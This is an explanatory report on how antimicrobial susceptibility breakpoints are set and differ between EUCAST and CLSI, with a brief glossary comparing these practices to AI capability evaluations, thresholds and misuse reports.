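# Antimicrobial resistance surveillance and the comparability of AI measurements

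## How does a laboratory call a bacterium resistant, and how is an AI model measured?

Antimicrobial resistance (AMR) is the ability of a microbe to survive a drug meant to kill it or stop its growth. Hospital laboratories test for it every day, because a doctor treating a bloodstream infection needs to know which antibiotics will still work. Health agencies also collect these results from many laboratories and publish figures such as the share of *Escherichia coli* infections in a country that resist a given drug. Governments rely on those figures when they decide which antibiotics to recommend.

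A laboratory measures how much of a drug it takes to stop a bacterium growing, compares that amount with a threshold set by a committee, and reports a category such as "susceptible" or "resistant". The category guides treatment. Surveillance programmes then add up the categories from many places to produce resistance figures.

Artificial intelligence (AI) testing follows a similar sequence. A developer or an outside tester gives a model a set of tasks and gets a score. If the score is high enough, the developer treats the model as having reached a dangerous level of ability and adds safeguards. Researchers and governments then try to compare such findings across companies and countries. This report compares the two fields because microbiologists have worked for decades to make their measurements comparable and have documented their errors in detail.

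Two committees set most thresholds in bacteriology. The European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing (EUCAST) dates from 1997. A European society of microbiologists runs it with the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) and several national committees, according to EUCAST's *Harmonisation of breakpoints for existing antimicrobial agents* (2025). The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), based in the United States, publishes the main alternative to EUCAST's thresholds. Both also publish the test methods that go with their thresholds.

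### The susceptibility test

A susceptibility test measures how well a drug stops the growth of an isolate, which is a bacterial strain grown from one patient sample, such as blood or urine. A technician spreads the sample on a plate of nutrient jelly, where the bacteria multiply overnight into visible colonies. The technician then picks colonies that stand well apart from the others. EUCAST's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) advises picking more than one, because a single colony may have lost the piece of DNA that carries its resistance.

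Next the technician stirs the colonies into salt water until the mixture, called the inoculum, reaches a standard cloudiness of 0.5 on the McFarland scale. For *E. coli*, that is roughly 100 to 200 million live bacteria per millilitre (EUCAST, 2023). The density matters because too many bacteria can make a drug look weaker than it is. EUCAST asks for exactly 0.5 but accepts that laboratories with simple light meters will work between 0.4 and 0.6.

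The reference method, broth microdilution, uses a plastic plate with rows of small wells, each holding liquid nutrient and a different concentration of the drug. By international convention, the concentrations form a doubling series based on 1 mg/L (0.25, 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on). The technician puts the same number of bacteria into every well, keeps the plate at about 35°C overnight, and checks which wells have stayed clear. The lowest concentration tested that stops visible growth is the minimum inhibitory concentration, or MIC. If the wells at 0.25, 0.5 and 1 mg/L turn cloudy and every well from 2 mg/L upwards stays clear, the MIC is 2 mg/L.

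Doubling the concentration from one well to the next lets a short row of wells cover a wide range. For amoxicillin and *E. coli*, *En Route towards European Clinical Breakpoints for Veterinary Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing* gives a distribution of MICs from 0.25 to 256 mg/L, a roughly thousandfold range that takes only eleven wells. But doubling also makes the measurement coarse, so an MIC of 2 mg/L means only that the concentration needed to stop growth was above 1 mg/L and no higher than 2 mg/L.

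Disk diffusion is a simpler method. The technician swabs the inoculum evenly over a plate of agar jelly and lays small paper disks on top, each loaded with a fixed amount of one drug. The drug seeps outwards and becomes less concentrated with distance, so the bacteria grow only where there is too little of it to stop them. After 16 to 20 hours a clear circle surrounds each disk, and the technician measures its width, called the zone diameter, in millimetres. A wide zone means that the drug works well, as does a low MIC.

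Zone diameters in millimetres have no fixed relation to MICs in mg/L, so the relation has to be established for each combination of drug and species. EUCAST does this by measuring both on the same isolates and plotting zone diameters against MICs. The collections in EUCAST's *Enterobacterales Calibration of zone diameter breakpoints to MIC values* (2026) deliberately include many isolates close to the thresholds, where a badly placed zone diameter breakpoint would do the most harm.

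The relation holds only if everybody runs the test the same way. The agar should be 4 mm deep. Disks should go on within 15 minutes of swabbing, and the plates should go into the incubator within another 15 minutes, because delay makes the zones systematically too large or too small. EUCAST warns that incubating *Cutibacterium acnes*, a skin bacterium, for longer than the standard time can widen the zones by 5 to 10 mm.

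Many laboratories instead use automated systems, which incubate a ready-made panel of wells, detect growth and print an MIC with a category. The manufacturer has to calibrate the system to broth microdilution, but the laboratory is fully responsible for the final report, according to EUCAST's *Disk Diffusion and Quality Control*.

To check the whole procedure, laboratories also test control strains, which are bacteria from culture collections with known results. For the *E. coli* control strain ATCC 25922 and the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, EUCAST's *Routine and extended internal quality control for MIC determination and disk diffusion* (2025) sets a target MIC of 0.008 mg/L, with an accepted range of 0.004 to 0.016, and a target zone of 33 mm, with an accepted range of 29 to 37. Laboratories should run their controls daily, or at least four times a week, and no more than one result in 20 should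 fall outside the range.

Controls can miss errors. Many automated panels hold only a few concentrations. If the lowest one for ciprofloxacin is 0.06 mg/L, the result for the *E. coli* control will be "0.06 or less", and it would be the same if a fault had multiplied every MIC by eight. EUCAST calls this kind of off-range control "a very poor control". Controls can also miss errors in tests of colistin, a last-resort antibiotic. EUCAST evaluated several colistin tests on 75 bacterial isolates and found that gradient tests, which use a strip carrying a rising concentration of the drug, gave MICs that were too low. It advises laboratories to avoid gradient tests for colistin even when the control results look right.

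### Why one dilution step means little

A laboratory that tests the same isolate on two different days may get an MIC of 1 mg/L the first time and 2 mg/L the second without making a mistake.

Part of the reason is rounding. If an isolate stops growing at 0.9 mg/L, it grows in the 0.5 mg/L well but not in the 1 mg/L well, so its MIC is reported as 1 mg/L. In a repeat test with a slightly denser inoculum, it takes 15% more drug to stop growth, or about 1.04 mg/L. The isolate now grows in the 1 mg/L well too, so its reported MIC doubles to 2 mg/L.

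The rest comes from small differences in handling that no laboratory can fully remove. The slide set *Lessons learned from internal QC* includes zone diameters for one control strain from 200 test occasions in Växjö, Sweden, in 2022, with 10 to 15 people reading the plates. It attributes the day-to-day variation to slight differences in preparing the inoculum, in incubation time and temperature, and in reading the zones.

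The standards allow for this. The accepted range for the *E. coli* control with ciprofloxacin is one doubling either side of the target. EUCAST keeps a public database of more than 30,000 sets of MICs from around the world. Its *MIC and Zone diameter distributions* reports that results from different methods rarely vary by more than one doubling. If a laboratory's typical value for ordinary bacteria is two or more doublings from the database's, the laboratory has probably made a mistake or used a poor method.

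A one-step shift in MIC changes the category only when an isolate's MIC is right beside a threshold, and most isolates' MICs are far from one. EUCAST therefore marks certain values as an "area of technical uncertainty", where laboratories should treat the category as doubtful.

### Breakpoints and the letters S, I and R

A breakpoint is the MIC or zone diameter at which an isolate changes category. A standards committee sets it, using evidence on doses, drug levels in the body and how patients fare. The current definitions stand in EUCAST's *Breakpoint tables for interpretation of MICs and zone diameters* (2026):

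- **S**, "susceptible, standard dosing regimen": treatment at the standard dose is very likely to succeed.
- **I**, "susceptible, increased exposure": treatment is very likely to succeed because the bacteria meet more of the drug, either through a changed dosing regimen or because the drug concentrates at the site of infection.
- **R**, "resistant": treatment is very likely to fail even with increased exposure.

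EUCAST publishes two breakpoints for each drug and species. If they are S ≤ 1 and R > 8 mg/L, an isolate with an MIC of 1 or less is S, one with an MIC of 2, 4 or 8 is I, and one with an MIC of 16 is R. If the two breakpoints are the same, there is no I category.

EUCAST and CLSI use the category I differently. EUCAST dropped the name "intermediate" in 2019, while CLSI kept it. For example, CLSI has no S category for colistin, only I and R, to signal that success with the drug is uncertain. EUCAST has no I for colistin because doctors cannot really raise the dose. Experts from both committees explained this in *January 2026 AAR Insights and Discussion* (2026), a set of answers published by the American Society for Microbiology. In it, Gunnar Kahlmeter of EUCAST said that for *Pseudomonas*, a common cause of hospital infections, EUCAST's I is equal to CLSI's S, with a reminder to pay attention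 to drug exposure.

EUCAST sometimes classifies every ordinary member of a species as I. EUCAST's *Ciprofloxacin* (2021) gives breakpoints for *Pseudomonas* of S ≤ 0.001 and R > 0.5 mg/L. The lower number is deliberately too low for ordinary strains to meet, so that laboratories don't report S and doctors use the higher dose.

### Wild type and the ECOFF

Clinical breakpoints are meant for treating patients, but microbiologists also want to know whether a bacterium has changed, regardless of how the change affects treatment. They compare it with the wild type, which means isolates of the same species without acquired resistance to the drug. The MICs of wild-type isolates vary, partly because of the test variation described above, but cluster around a typical value. The highest MIC of the wild type is the epidemiological cut-off value (abbreviated ECOFF, or ECV by CLSI). An isolate with a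 higher MIC has very probably acquired a resistance mechanism, through a mutation or a gene from other bacteria.

The table below shows invented results for 100 *E. coli* isolates tested against ciprofloxacin. The ECOFF is 0.06 mg/L, and the 2021 EUCAST clinical breakpoints are S ≤ 0.25 mg/L and R > 0.5 mg/L.

| MIC (mg/L) | Isolates | By the ECOFF | By the clinical breakpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
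| 0.004 | 4 | wild type | S |
| 0.008 | 26 | wild type | S |
| 0.016 | 32 | wild type | S |
| 0.03 | 10 | wild type | S |
| 0.06 | 3 | wild type | S |
| 0.125 | 4 | not wild type | S |
| 0.25 | 6 | not wild type | S |
| 0.5 | 2 | not wild type | I |
| 1 | 1 | not wild type | R |
| 2 or more | 12 | not wild type | R |

Of the 100 isolates, 25 have acquired resistance according to the ECOFF, and 13 are resistant according to the clinical breakpoints. Both counts are correct. Ciprofloxacin would probably still cure patients who carry the other 12 isolates, in two cases only with increased exposure to the drug. A doctor choosing a drug needs the clinical category, while a health agency monitoring for future resistance may care more about the 25, because resistance often builds up gradually and EUCAST notes that changes below the clinical breakpoint can develop into clinical resistance over time.

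The two values sometimes coincide. Patients with *Salmonella* infections that had spread through the body responded poorly to ciprofloxacin even when the resistance was slight, so EUCAST made the ECOFF of 0.06 mg/L the clinical breakpoint for *Salmonella*. An MIC of 0.125 mg/L therefore counts as S in *E. coli* and R in *Salmonella*. In other cases the values differ. For the urinary antibiotic nitrofurantoin and *Enterococcus faecalis*, the ECOFF is 32 mg/L and the clinical breakpoint is 64 mg/L.

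A drug can also fail against wild-type bacteria. *Klebsiella pneumoniae* resists ampicillin even without an acquired resistance mechanism, and EUCAST tells laboratories to expect this resistance without testing for it.

A clinical breakpoint can move when doctors change the dose or manufacturers change the formulation, while the ECOFF does not depend on how anyone uses the drug. *The European Union Summary Report on Antimicrobial Resistance*, which covers bacteria from humans, animals and food, makes this distinction. Much European monitoring of animals and food uses ECOFFs for this reason. Clinical breakpoints differ between countries and change over the years, and Kahlmeter said in the ASM discussion that ECOFFs avoid these problems.

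An ECOFF has to rest on data from several sources so that it doesn't reflect one laboratory's practices. EUCAST requires at least five separate distributions to set an ECOFF, and labels a value based on three or four as tentative. Kahlmeter and Turnidge (2023), in *Wild-type distributions of minimum inhibitory concentrations and epidemiological cut-off values*, describe the wild type as a reference for MIC values that are otherwise only relative. The pooled data cannot be used to calculate resistance rates, because some contributors deliberately chose collections with many resistant isolates and others chose collections with few.

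### The networks that add up the results

Two surveillance systems collect much of the international data on antimicrobial resistance. The European Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance Network (EARS-Net), which the ECDC coordinates, covers the European Union, Iceland and Norway. It collects routine test results from clinical laboratories for eight bacterial species or groups, including *E. coli* and *Staphylococcus aureus*, according to the Technical University of Denmark (DTU, 2026). The World Health Organization (WHO) launched the Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS) in 2015, and countries around the world send it their national data.

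### The terms for AI models

A **capability evaluation** is a test of what an AI model can do, usually a set of tasks with a score. A well-known example is MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from law to high-school physics, each with four possible answers. The score is the percentage the model gets right, and random guessing would get about 25%. The best models have long scored near the top, and testers have moved on to harder material, including long office or programming tasks.

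The **test setup** is everything about an evaluation other than the model and the tasks: the prompts, tools, time, number of attempts and grading. When Google announced its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023, it gave two scores for the model on the same MMLU questions. The model got 83.7% when it saw five sample questions with answers and then answered each question once. It got 90.0% when it reasoned step by step and Google drew on 32 sampled answers to each question.

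A **capability threshold** is a level of ability at which a developer or law requires added safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own safety rules, a model reached the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then had to have safeguards in place before releasing the model.

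A **misuse report** is a published or filed account of people using an AI system to cause harm. In November 2025, Anthropic published one about a group of hackers that it believed the Chinese state sponsored. The group had used Anthropic's Claude Code tool to try to break into about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases.

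## Why do EUCAST and CLSI draw the line in different places?

A committee that sets a breakpoint has to predict from an MIC whether a drug will cure a patient. It has several kinds of evidence, some of it limited, and has to choose how cautious to be. Two committees can therefore choose different numbers for the same drug and bacteria, or the same number with a different category (S, I or R).

### From a dose to a breakpoint

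EUCAST's procedure for existing drugs starts with how doctors use them. National committees report the doses common in their countries, the infections doctors treat with the drug, and whether it comes as a tablet or an infusion. Where most countries share a dose, EUCAST adopts it as the standard. It normally bases the S breakpoint on this standard dose and the R breakpoint on a higher dose, if doctors use one. EUCAST also wants the full distribution of MICs for each species, and rejects much published work because it gives only summary figures or the final categories.

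The next step is to connect the dose with the MIC. Pharmacokinetics describes how a drug's concentration in the body rises and falls after a dose. Researchers measure it in volunteers or patients and count only the free drug, because the part that sticks to blood proteins does not act on bacteria. Pharmacodynamics describes how much exposure stops or kills the bacteria, which researchers often work out in infected mice. For levofloxacin, an antibiotic related to ciprofloxacin, the total exposure over a day matters most. For meropenem, an intravenous drug for severe infections, the share of time that the free drug stays above the MIC matters most.

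Some people clear a drug much faster than others, so a breakpoint based on the average patient would be too high for many. Committees therefore use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer generates thousands of imaginary patients, gives each one a random clearance rate within a realistic range, and calculates the drug concentrations hour by hour. The committee then looks for the highest MIC at which nearly all of these patients get enough exposure.

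EUCAST (2009) started its rationale for the meropenem breakpoints from animal experiments, in which the concentration of free meropenem had to stay above the MIC for 40 to 50% of the time between doses to cut the number of bacteria a hundredfold. The standard dose was 1 g every eight hours, infused over 30 minutes. Simulated patients cleared half of the drug every 1.04 hours on average, with a standard deviation of 19%. EUCAST allowed for 95% of the variation between patients and arrived at S ≤ 2 mg/L. For the R breakpoint, it assumed a dose of 2 g and arrived at R > 8 mg/L.

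A simplified calculation with the same averages gives nearly the same answer. When the infusion ends, the average patient has about 37 mg/L of free drug. The concentration halves every 1.04 hours and drops below 2 mg/L about 4.9 hours after the infusion began, which is 61% of the eight hours. A patient who clears the drug unusually fast, with a half-life of 0.65 hours, stays above 2 mg/L for only 39% of the time, which is just about enough. The table shows the results for this second patient with other doses and MICs.

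| MIC (mg/L) | 1 g over 30 minutes | 2 g over 30 minutes | 2 g over 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39% | 47% | 67% |
| 4 | 31% | 39% | 58% |
| 8 | 22% | 31% | 47% |
| 16 | 13% | 22% | 33% |

Doubling the dose doubles every concentration, so it raises the breakpoint by one step, from 2 to 4 mg/L. A slower infusion keeps the drug in the blood for longer and raises the breakpoint another step, to 8 mg/L. EUCAST's *Meropenem* (2024), the current version of the rationale, gives the high dose as 2 g over three hours. The same isolate, with an MIC of 8 mg/L, is therefore treatable with the high-dose regimen but not with the standard one.

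The exposure target matters as much as the dose. If the committee required 50% of the time instead of 40%, the fast-clearing patient on 1 g would meet the target only up to an MIC of 0.5 mg/L, two steps lower. The experiments do not determine the target that precisely. In 2009 EUCAST gave a range of 35 to 55% for a hundredfold fall in bacteria, and in 2024 it gave the same range for a tenfold fall.

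Patient data that could settle such questions are often scarce. EUCAST accepts that for older drugs nobody may have formally collected data linking MICs to outcomes, and that patients may have received the drug together with others. For levofloxacin there is at least one direct study, described in EUCAST's *Levofloxacin* (2021), which followed 47 patients with hospital-acquired pneumonia. Patients whose total daily exposure was more than 87 times the MIC were four times more likely to clear the bacteria. The researchers concluded that the S breakpoint should be 0.5 mg/L for *Pseudomonas* and for *E. coli* and its relatives. EUCAST uses 0.5 mg/L for *E. coli*, but the patients in the study received 750 mg a day and EUCAST's standard dose is 500 mg.

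### Seven sets of breakpoints in Europe

National committees in Europe set different breakpoints because they had so many choices to make. Laboratories there have used at least seven sets of breakpoints. In 2002 the United Kingdom, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden each had an active committee, and many countries without one said they followed CLSI.

Under the old meropenem breakpoints, a laboratory would have reported an *E. coli* isolate with an MIC of 4 mg/L as S in Britain or France, I in Sweden and R in Norway. Differences in dosing may explain part of this. British and French doctors commonly gave 1 g three times a day, while Norwegian and Swedish doctors sometimes gave half as much. But the maximum dose was 2 g three times a day in all six countries, and their R breakpoints still ranged from above 2 to above 8 mg/L.

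The World Health Organization had commissioned an international effort to standardise testing, but it failed, according to EUCAST's own history (2024). The European society of microbiologists founded EUCAST in 1997 and restructured it in 2001 and 2002. National breakpoint committees got seats on its steering committee, which decides on breakpoints. By 2010 EUCAST had harmonised breakpoints for all drugs in common use in Europe. It had set out to fix comparisons of resistance rates between countries, which by its own account were misleading.

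CLSI is older than EUCAST. It began in 1968 as the National Committee for Clinical Laboratory Standards, published its first document on susceptibility testing in 1975, and took its present name in 2005. Laboratories in more than 50 countries use its standards, so Europe's agreement reduced the number of competing systems but did not create a single global one.

### How much do doses explain?

Different doses have rarely caused EUCAST and CLSI to set different breakpoints, according to *The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute Subcommittee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility Testing* (Weinstein and Lewis, 2020), written by the chair and vice-chair of that subcommittee. Companies often use the same clinical trials to get a drug approved in the United States and Europe, so the doses tend to match. Weinstein and Lewis expected dosing to cause more problems with older drugs and in parts of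 the world with different prescribing habits. They also found that most differences between the S breakpoints are a single doubling, which is no more than the error of the test.

Even a one-step difference between breakpoints can have a large effect on reported resistance rates for some drugs when many isolates have MICs close to the breakpoints.

Differences in dosing cause further problems among the countries that use EUCAST's system. EUCAST's *Clinical Breakpoint Tables v. 16.0* (2026) lists the doses on which the breakpoints are based and warns that the breakpoints may not be valid where national practice differs significantly. A country's laboratories can therefore follow EUCAST exactly and still produce unreliable categories if its doctors prescribe lower doses.

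### Keeping the wild type in one piece

EUCAST has a rule that a breakpoint should never split the wild type, as Holzknecht (2026) told a workshop of Nordic microbiologists in *Background for new carbapenem breakpoints and comments*. The reason is test error. In EUCAST's data up to 2009 for meropenem and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, 11,880 isolates had an MIC of 0.5 mg/L and 8,751 had an MIC of 1 mg/L. The ECOFF is 2 mg/L, so both groups belong to the wild type. With a breakpoint of S ≤ 0.5, thousands of these isolates could change category when retested.

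The rule is hard to apply when the standard dose may not be enough for all of the wild type. EUCAST then puts all of the wild type in the I category by setting the S breakpoint at 0.001 mg/L, as it did for ciprofloxacin and *Pseudomonas*. EUCAST's *Proposed revision of breakpoints for meropenem against Pseudomonas and Acinetobacter species* (April 2026) would do the same for meropenem, changing the breakpoints from S ≤ 2 and R > 8 to S ≤ 0.001 and R > 4. The Swedish national committee had suggested the change, and EUCAST agreed because these bacteria often cause serious infections in parts of the body that are hard for drugs to reach.

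Many of the specialists who answered the consultation objected, and EUCAST published their comments with the committee's replies in *Proposed revision of meropenem breakpoints against Pseudomonas and Acinetobacter species* (2026). Several pointed out that the two trials cited in the proposal had compared high-dose meropenem with other treatments, not with a lower dose. EUCAST conceded this and cited a newer study of intensive care patients, in which a smaller share of the 1,144 patients on the high dose died than of the 572 on the low dose. That study was observational, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

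Others wanted to match the dose to the isolate. They argued that a *Pseudomonas* with an MIC of 0.25 mg/L does not need twice the usual dose. EUCAST replied that MIC differences within the wild type usually come from the test, not the isolate, so the ECOFF should determine the dose. EUCAST's *Guidance for Antimicrobial Agent Developers Considering a Modification* (2026), which it is issuing jointly with CLSI, provides good support for this. In it, the accepted range for a single control strain covers three or sometimes four neighbouring concentrations, to allow for variation between laboratories, and the wild type of a whole species should cover three to five. Test variation could therefore account for most of the spread within the wild type, though perhaps not all.

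On the exposure target, two microbiologists in Copenhagen cited studies in which the standard dose kept meropenem above an MIC of 2 to 4 mg/L for 40% of the time, even in critically ill patients. EUCAST replied that 40% is near the low end of the range and questioned whether it is enough for such patients. Neither side could cite an experiment that settles the question. An Italian specialist also raised the risk of higher doses, citing modelling that predicts nerve damage in more than 30% of patients with weak kidneys who receive 6 g a day. EUCAST cited a trial that found no difference in side effects between 1 g and 2 g doses.

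The Norwegian committee welcomed the proposal, but several Dutch and British groups opposed it. EUCAST's *Review of carbapenem, carbapenem-beta-lactamase inhibitor and ceftazidime-avibactam breakpoints* (2026) announced that EUCAST would write another proposal later in 2026, for version 17.0 of its tables. Version 17.0 is due in January 2027, according to EUCAST's *Public Consultations*.

A change like this can also affect surveillance data. During an earlier round of the same review, the UK Health Security Agency warned that new breakpoints might make resistance appear to rise in national data. EUCAST replied in *Proposed revision of breakpoints for carbapenems with and without inhibitors* (2026) that few isolates have MICs near the old R breakpoints, so the figures should not change much.

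### What does the letter I mean?

The widest gap between EUCAST and CLSI concerns a word and not a number. A EUCAST slide in a presentation from the Rome health authority ASL Roma 1 lists four meanings that the old "intermediate" category combined:

- The effect of treatment was uncertain.
- The drug would work where the body concentrates it, for example in urine.
- The drug would work at a higher dose.
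- The category served as a buffer, so that a small laboratory error would not turn an S into an R.

A doctor who saw an "I" result could not tell which of these meanings the laboratory intended. In 2019 EUCAST kept the two meanings that concern exposure and dropped the others. Laboratories are now supposed to deal with doubtful measurements before they report to the doctor.

CLSI kept the buffer. Weinstein and Lewis argued that MIC tests always vary a little, and that without a buffer some treatable isolates would be classified as R. The doctor might then rule out a drug that could have saved the patient. CLSI also has a separate category, "susceptible dose-dependent", for drugs that doctors often give at several different doses and that work against isolates with higher MICs at the maximum dose. According to Weinstein and Lewis, this category means much the same to a doctor as EUCAST's I.

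CLSI used its buffer, the intermediate category, widely. In *Time to switch from CLSI to EUCAST?* (2019), Cusack, Ashley and colleagues compared the 2018 zone diameter breakpoints for *E. coli* and related bacteria. They found an intermediate category in 64 of CLSI's 69 breakpoints and 24 of EUCAST's 48.

Colistin has an I category in CLSI's tables but not in EUCAST's, which shows how differently the two organizations now use the category. In the January 2026 ASM discussion, Patricia Simner, speaking for CLSI, explained that an I result for colistin means doctors should first consider any other drug that tests as susceptible. If they use colistin, they should give a large first dose and then the highest dose the patient's kidneys allow.

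For *Pseudomonas*, EUCAST's I corresponds to CLSI's S, so the two give similar advice under different letters. Simner said in the same discussion that the breakpoints are similar and that the main differences are in how the categories are defined. Anyone who counts only S results would find a much smaller share of *Pseudomonas* to be susceptible in Europe, even if the bacteria were identical.

EUCAST's definition is clearer on paper, but doctors have been slow to adopt it. When a participant from Pakistan asked in the ASM discussion how to explain the new I to clinicians, Gunnar Kahlmeter of EUCAST replied that European countries had faced the same problem, and that "within a year or two, everyone has accepted the change". Six months later, in its replies on meropenem, EUCAST "regretfully" acknowledged that many places had not fully understood the new definition. EUCAST's later statement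 fits the other evidence better. Max Kernich, a microbiologist in Adelaide, had told the committee that even extensive teaching did not clear up the confusion in his area.

The new I category causes difficulty partly because it covers two kinds of bacteria. Some are ordinary members of a species that always needs a high dose, and others have acquired a little resistance. Kernich proposed keeping I for the second kind and leaving doses to national guidelines. Australia's guidelines advise the standard dose of meropenem for most infections, so a EUCAST report would contradict them. EUCAST declined the proposal, saying that it could not take account of every country's guidelines and that national committees should adapt its recommendations.

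Misunderstanding the letter I has consequences for patients. British microbiologists warned that if meropenem comes back as I and the newer combination meropenem-vaborbactam comes back as S, doctors will choose the combination, even though it is hardly ever better against *Pseudomonas* than meropenem alone at the same dose. *The lingering legacy of one letter in antimicrobial susceptibility testing* (Ali and Fitzpatrick, 2025) likewise argues that doctors who misread I may prescribe drugs that act on more kinds of bacteria than necessary.

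### Who decides, and who pays?

In the United States, the law gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), rather than CLSI or EUCAST, authority over breakpoints. The FDA used to print them in each drug's label, where they easily went out of date. After the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, it moved them to a website and began to recognise CLSI breakpoints, though not all of them. In the ASM discussion, Kahlmeter said that CLSI has to respect FDA processes, while EUCAST cooperates with the European Medicines Agency but has no legal duty to follow it.

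For years this arrangement left American laboratories with two domestic sets of breakpoints. In a letter to the FDA, the College of American Pathologists (2023) complained that the new system had not led the agency to accept many more up-to-date breakpoints. Its example was daptomycin for *Enterococcus faecium*, a cause of bloodstream infections in hospitals. The FDA had never approved the drug for this species, although laboratories needed to test and report it. In January 2025 the FDA recognised a large number of CLSI breakpoints, including many for uncommon bacteria, which removed much of the difference between the two sets.

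CLSI and EUCAST also differ in who can vote. CLSI's voting members are individual experts from any country. Employees of companies that depend mainly on drug sales cannot vote, but they can advise, join working groups and speak at meetings. The subcommittee meets in person twice a year and votes openly, usually with 150 to 200 people present. Weinstein and Lewis defend industry's involvement, arguing that companies have knowledge the committee needs and that openness limits their influence.

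EUCAST's steering committee consists of its officers, delegates from the national breakpoint committees and two representatives of the wider membership. Weinstein and Lewis, writing as leaders of CLSI, say that the committee makes decisions "behind closed doors" and does not routinely publish its members' declarations of interest. EUCAST does publish minutes, detailed rationale documents and, as with meropenem, critical comments and its replies. Cusack and colleagues saw this transparency and the absence of formal industry representation as reasons to prefer EUCAST, but Weinstein and Lewis say that industry has representatives on EUCAST's larger general committee. EUCAST's rules also allow companies to present data to the steering committee.

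The two systems make different influences on a breakpoint easier to see. Outsiders can watch a CLSI vote but may find it hard to learn afterwards why that breakpoint was chosen. They cannot attend the EUCAST meeting where the committee chose the target for meropenem, but they can retrace much of the calculation from the published figures.

Poorer countries have a limited say in both EUCAST and CLSI. Kahlmeter said in the ASM discussion that a country such as Nigeria can form a national committee, send a member to EUCAST's general committee and comment in consultations. But the general committee's members, who come from dozens of countries, share only two seats on the steering committee. For CLSI, Weinstein and Lewis mention experts from Australia, Japan, China, Canada and Latin America, but none from Africa.

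Price used to be a clear advantage for EUCAST, whose documents are free. Kassim, Omuse and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Clinical Laboratory Standards Institute and European Committee on Antimicrobial Susceptibility*, put the cost of CLSI's main documents at 500 US dollars a year and called it prohibitive for poor laboratories. That advantage has since shrunk. By January 2026, anyone could read certain CLSI documents online after registering with an email address, and CLSI had introduced lower prices for countries with low national incomes. It has also translated its main tables into Spanish and Japanese.

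Switching to EUCAST can cost a laboratory more than it saves on CLSI documents. Cusack and colleagues worked in a network of laboratories in Laos, Thailand and Cambodia that considered the switch. Some bacteria grow only on agar with added blood, and EUCAST requires horse blood. The laboratories in Laos and Cambodia could not obtain it and were using goat and sheep blood. EUCAST also had no disk test for gonorrhoea. Using test strips instead of disks would have cost the laboratory in Vientiane about 1,200 dollars a year, against savings of 342 to 504 dollars on CLSI documents.

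The network at first decided to stay with CLSI, mainly to keep its data comparable with those of other laboratories in the same countries. Laos later planned a national switch to EUCAST for 2019, while the laboratories in Thailand and Cambodia stayed with CLSI. A laboratory that switches alone can compare its results with Europe's but no longer with its neighbours', so the decision makes more sense for a whole country than for a single hospital.

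### Merge, or work side by side?

Kahlmeter and Christian Giske of EUCAST debated the differences with Thomas Kirn and Susan Sharp in the *Journal of Clinical Microbiology* in 2019. In the same journal the following year, Weinstein and Lewis wrote that harmonisation would reduce confusion for laboratories and doctors and let manufacturers update their test systems more cheaply. It would also simplify global surveillance, because surveillance relies on routine hospital results.

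They weighed this against the work of reviewing every older drug, often to remove a one-doubling difference that no patient would notice. They also expected both organisations to "stay in the business of revising breakpoints", so they proposed closer cooperation on selected priorities rather than a merger. They complained that EUCAST's chair had been an appointed adviser to CLSI for more than a decade, while EUCAST had given CLSI no such role.

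The cost argument is reasonable for any single breakpoint, but it leaves out the burden on people who compare countries. They have to deal with all the small differences at once, and also with the different meanings of the "I" category, which work on individual drugs would not remove.

The two bodies have since come closest on laboratory technique. Both use broth microdilution as the reference method, and their joint guidance for drug developers will be identical in both series of documents. They set up a joint group to agree on how much drug new test disks should contain, but older disks still differ. Cusack and colleagues counted 13 drugs for which the two standards required different amounts, and CLSI had decided that changing its own disks would cost a lot and do little for patients. Simner warned in the ASM discussion that a laboratory that adopts a breakpoint from the other organisation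 must also use that organisation's test method.

EUCAST and CLSI have separately reached the same conclusion on some drugs. EUCAST never set a breakpoint for doxycycline against *Acinetobacter*, a hospital bacterium, because it found the clinical evidence unconvincing. CLSI had one, but Contagion's *What's New in 2025* (2026) reported that its subcommittee approved removing it in 2025. Both committees have also withdrawn their breakpoints for a group of *Burkholderia* species for lack of evidence.

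There has been no such movement on the categories. Kahlmeter, asked in January 2026 what had divided the committees most, said they agree most easily on technical matters such as disks and incubation, and sometimes less easily on policy and strategy. Anyone combining results from the two systems still has to translate an S or an I from one into the terms of the other.

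## How far does the choice of breakpoint change the reported resistance rate?

When a committee moves a breakpoint, or a laboratory switches from CLSI's tables to EUCAST's, some isolates change category even though the bacteria are the same. The number that change depends on the isolates' MICs. The table below shows invented ciprofloxacin results for 100 *E. coli* isolates.

| MIC (mg/L) | Isolates | CLSI before 2019 | CLSI since 2019 | EUCAST 2026 |
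|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 or less | 55 | S | S | S |
| 0.5 | 5 | S | I | I |
| 1 | 8 | S | R | R |
| 2 | 7 | I | R | R |
| 4 or more | 25 | R | R | R |

According to *Impact of Reappraisal of Fluoroquinolone Minimum Inhibitory Concentration Susceptibility Breakpoints*, CLSI used to classify *E. coli* and its relatives as susceptible (S) at MICs up to 1 mg/L and resistant (R) at 4 mg/L or above. In 2019 CLSI lowered these values to 0.25 and 1 mg/L. EUCAST's current breakpoints of S ≤ 0.25 and R > 0.5 mg/L have the same effect, because MICs are measured in doubling steps and the next step above 0.5 is 1.

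The resistance rate is 25% under the old CLSI breakpoints and 40% under the other two sets. The difference comes from 15 isolates with MICs of 1 or 2 mg/L. In general, changing the R breakpoint changes the resistance rate by the share of isolates whose MICs lie between the old and new values.

So nobody can convert an old rate into a new one without knowing the MICs. Suppose a second hospital also has 25 isolates with MICs of 4 mg/L or more, but its other 75 all have MICs of 0.25 mg/L or less. Under the old breakpoints, both hospitals report 25% resistance. Under the new ones, the first reports 40% and the second still reports 25%.

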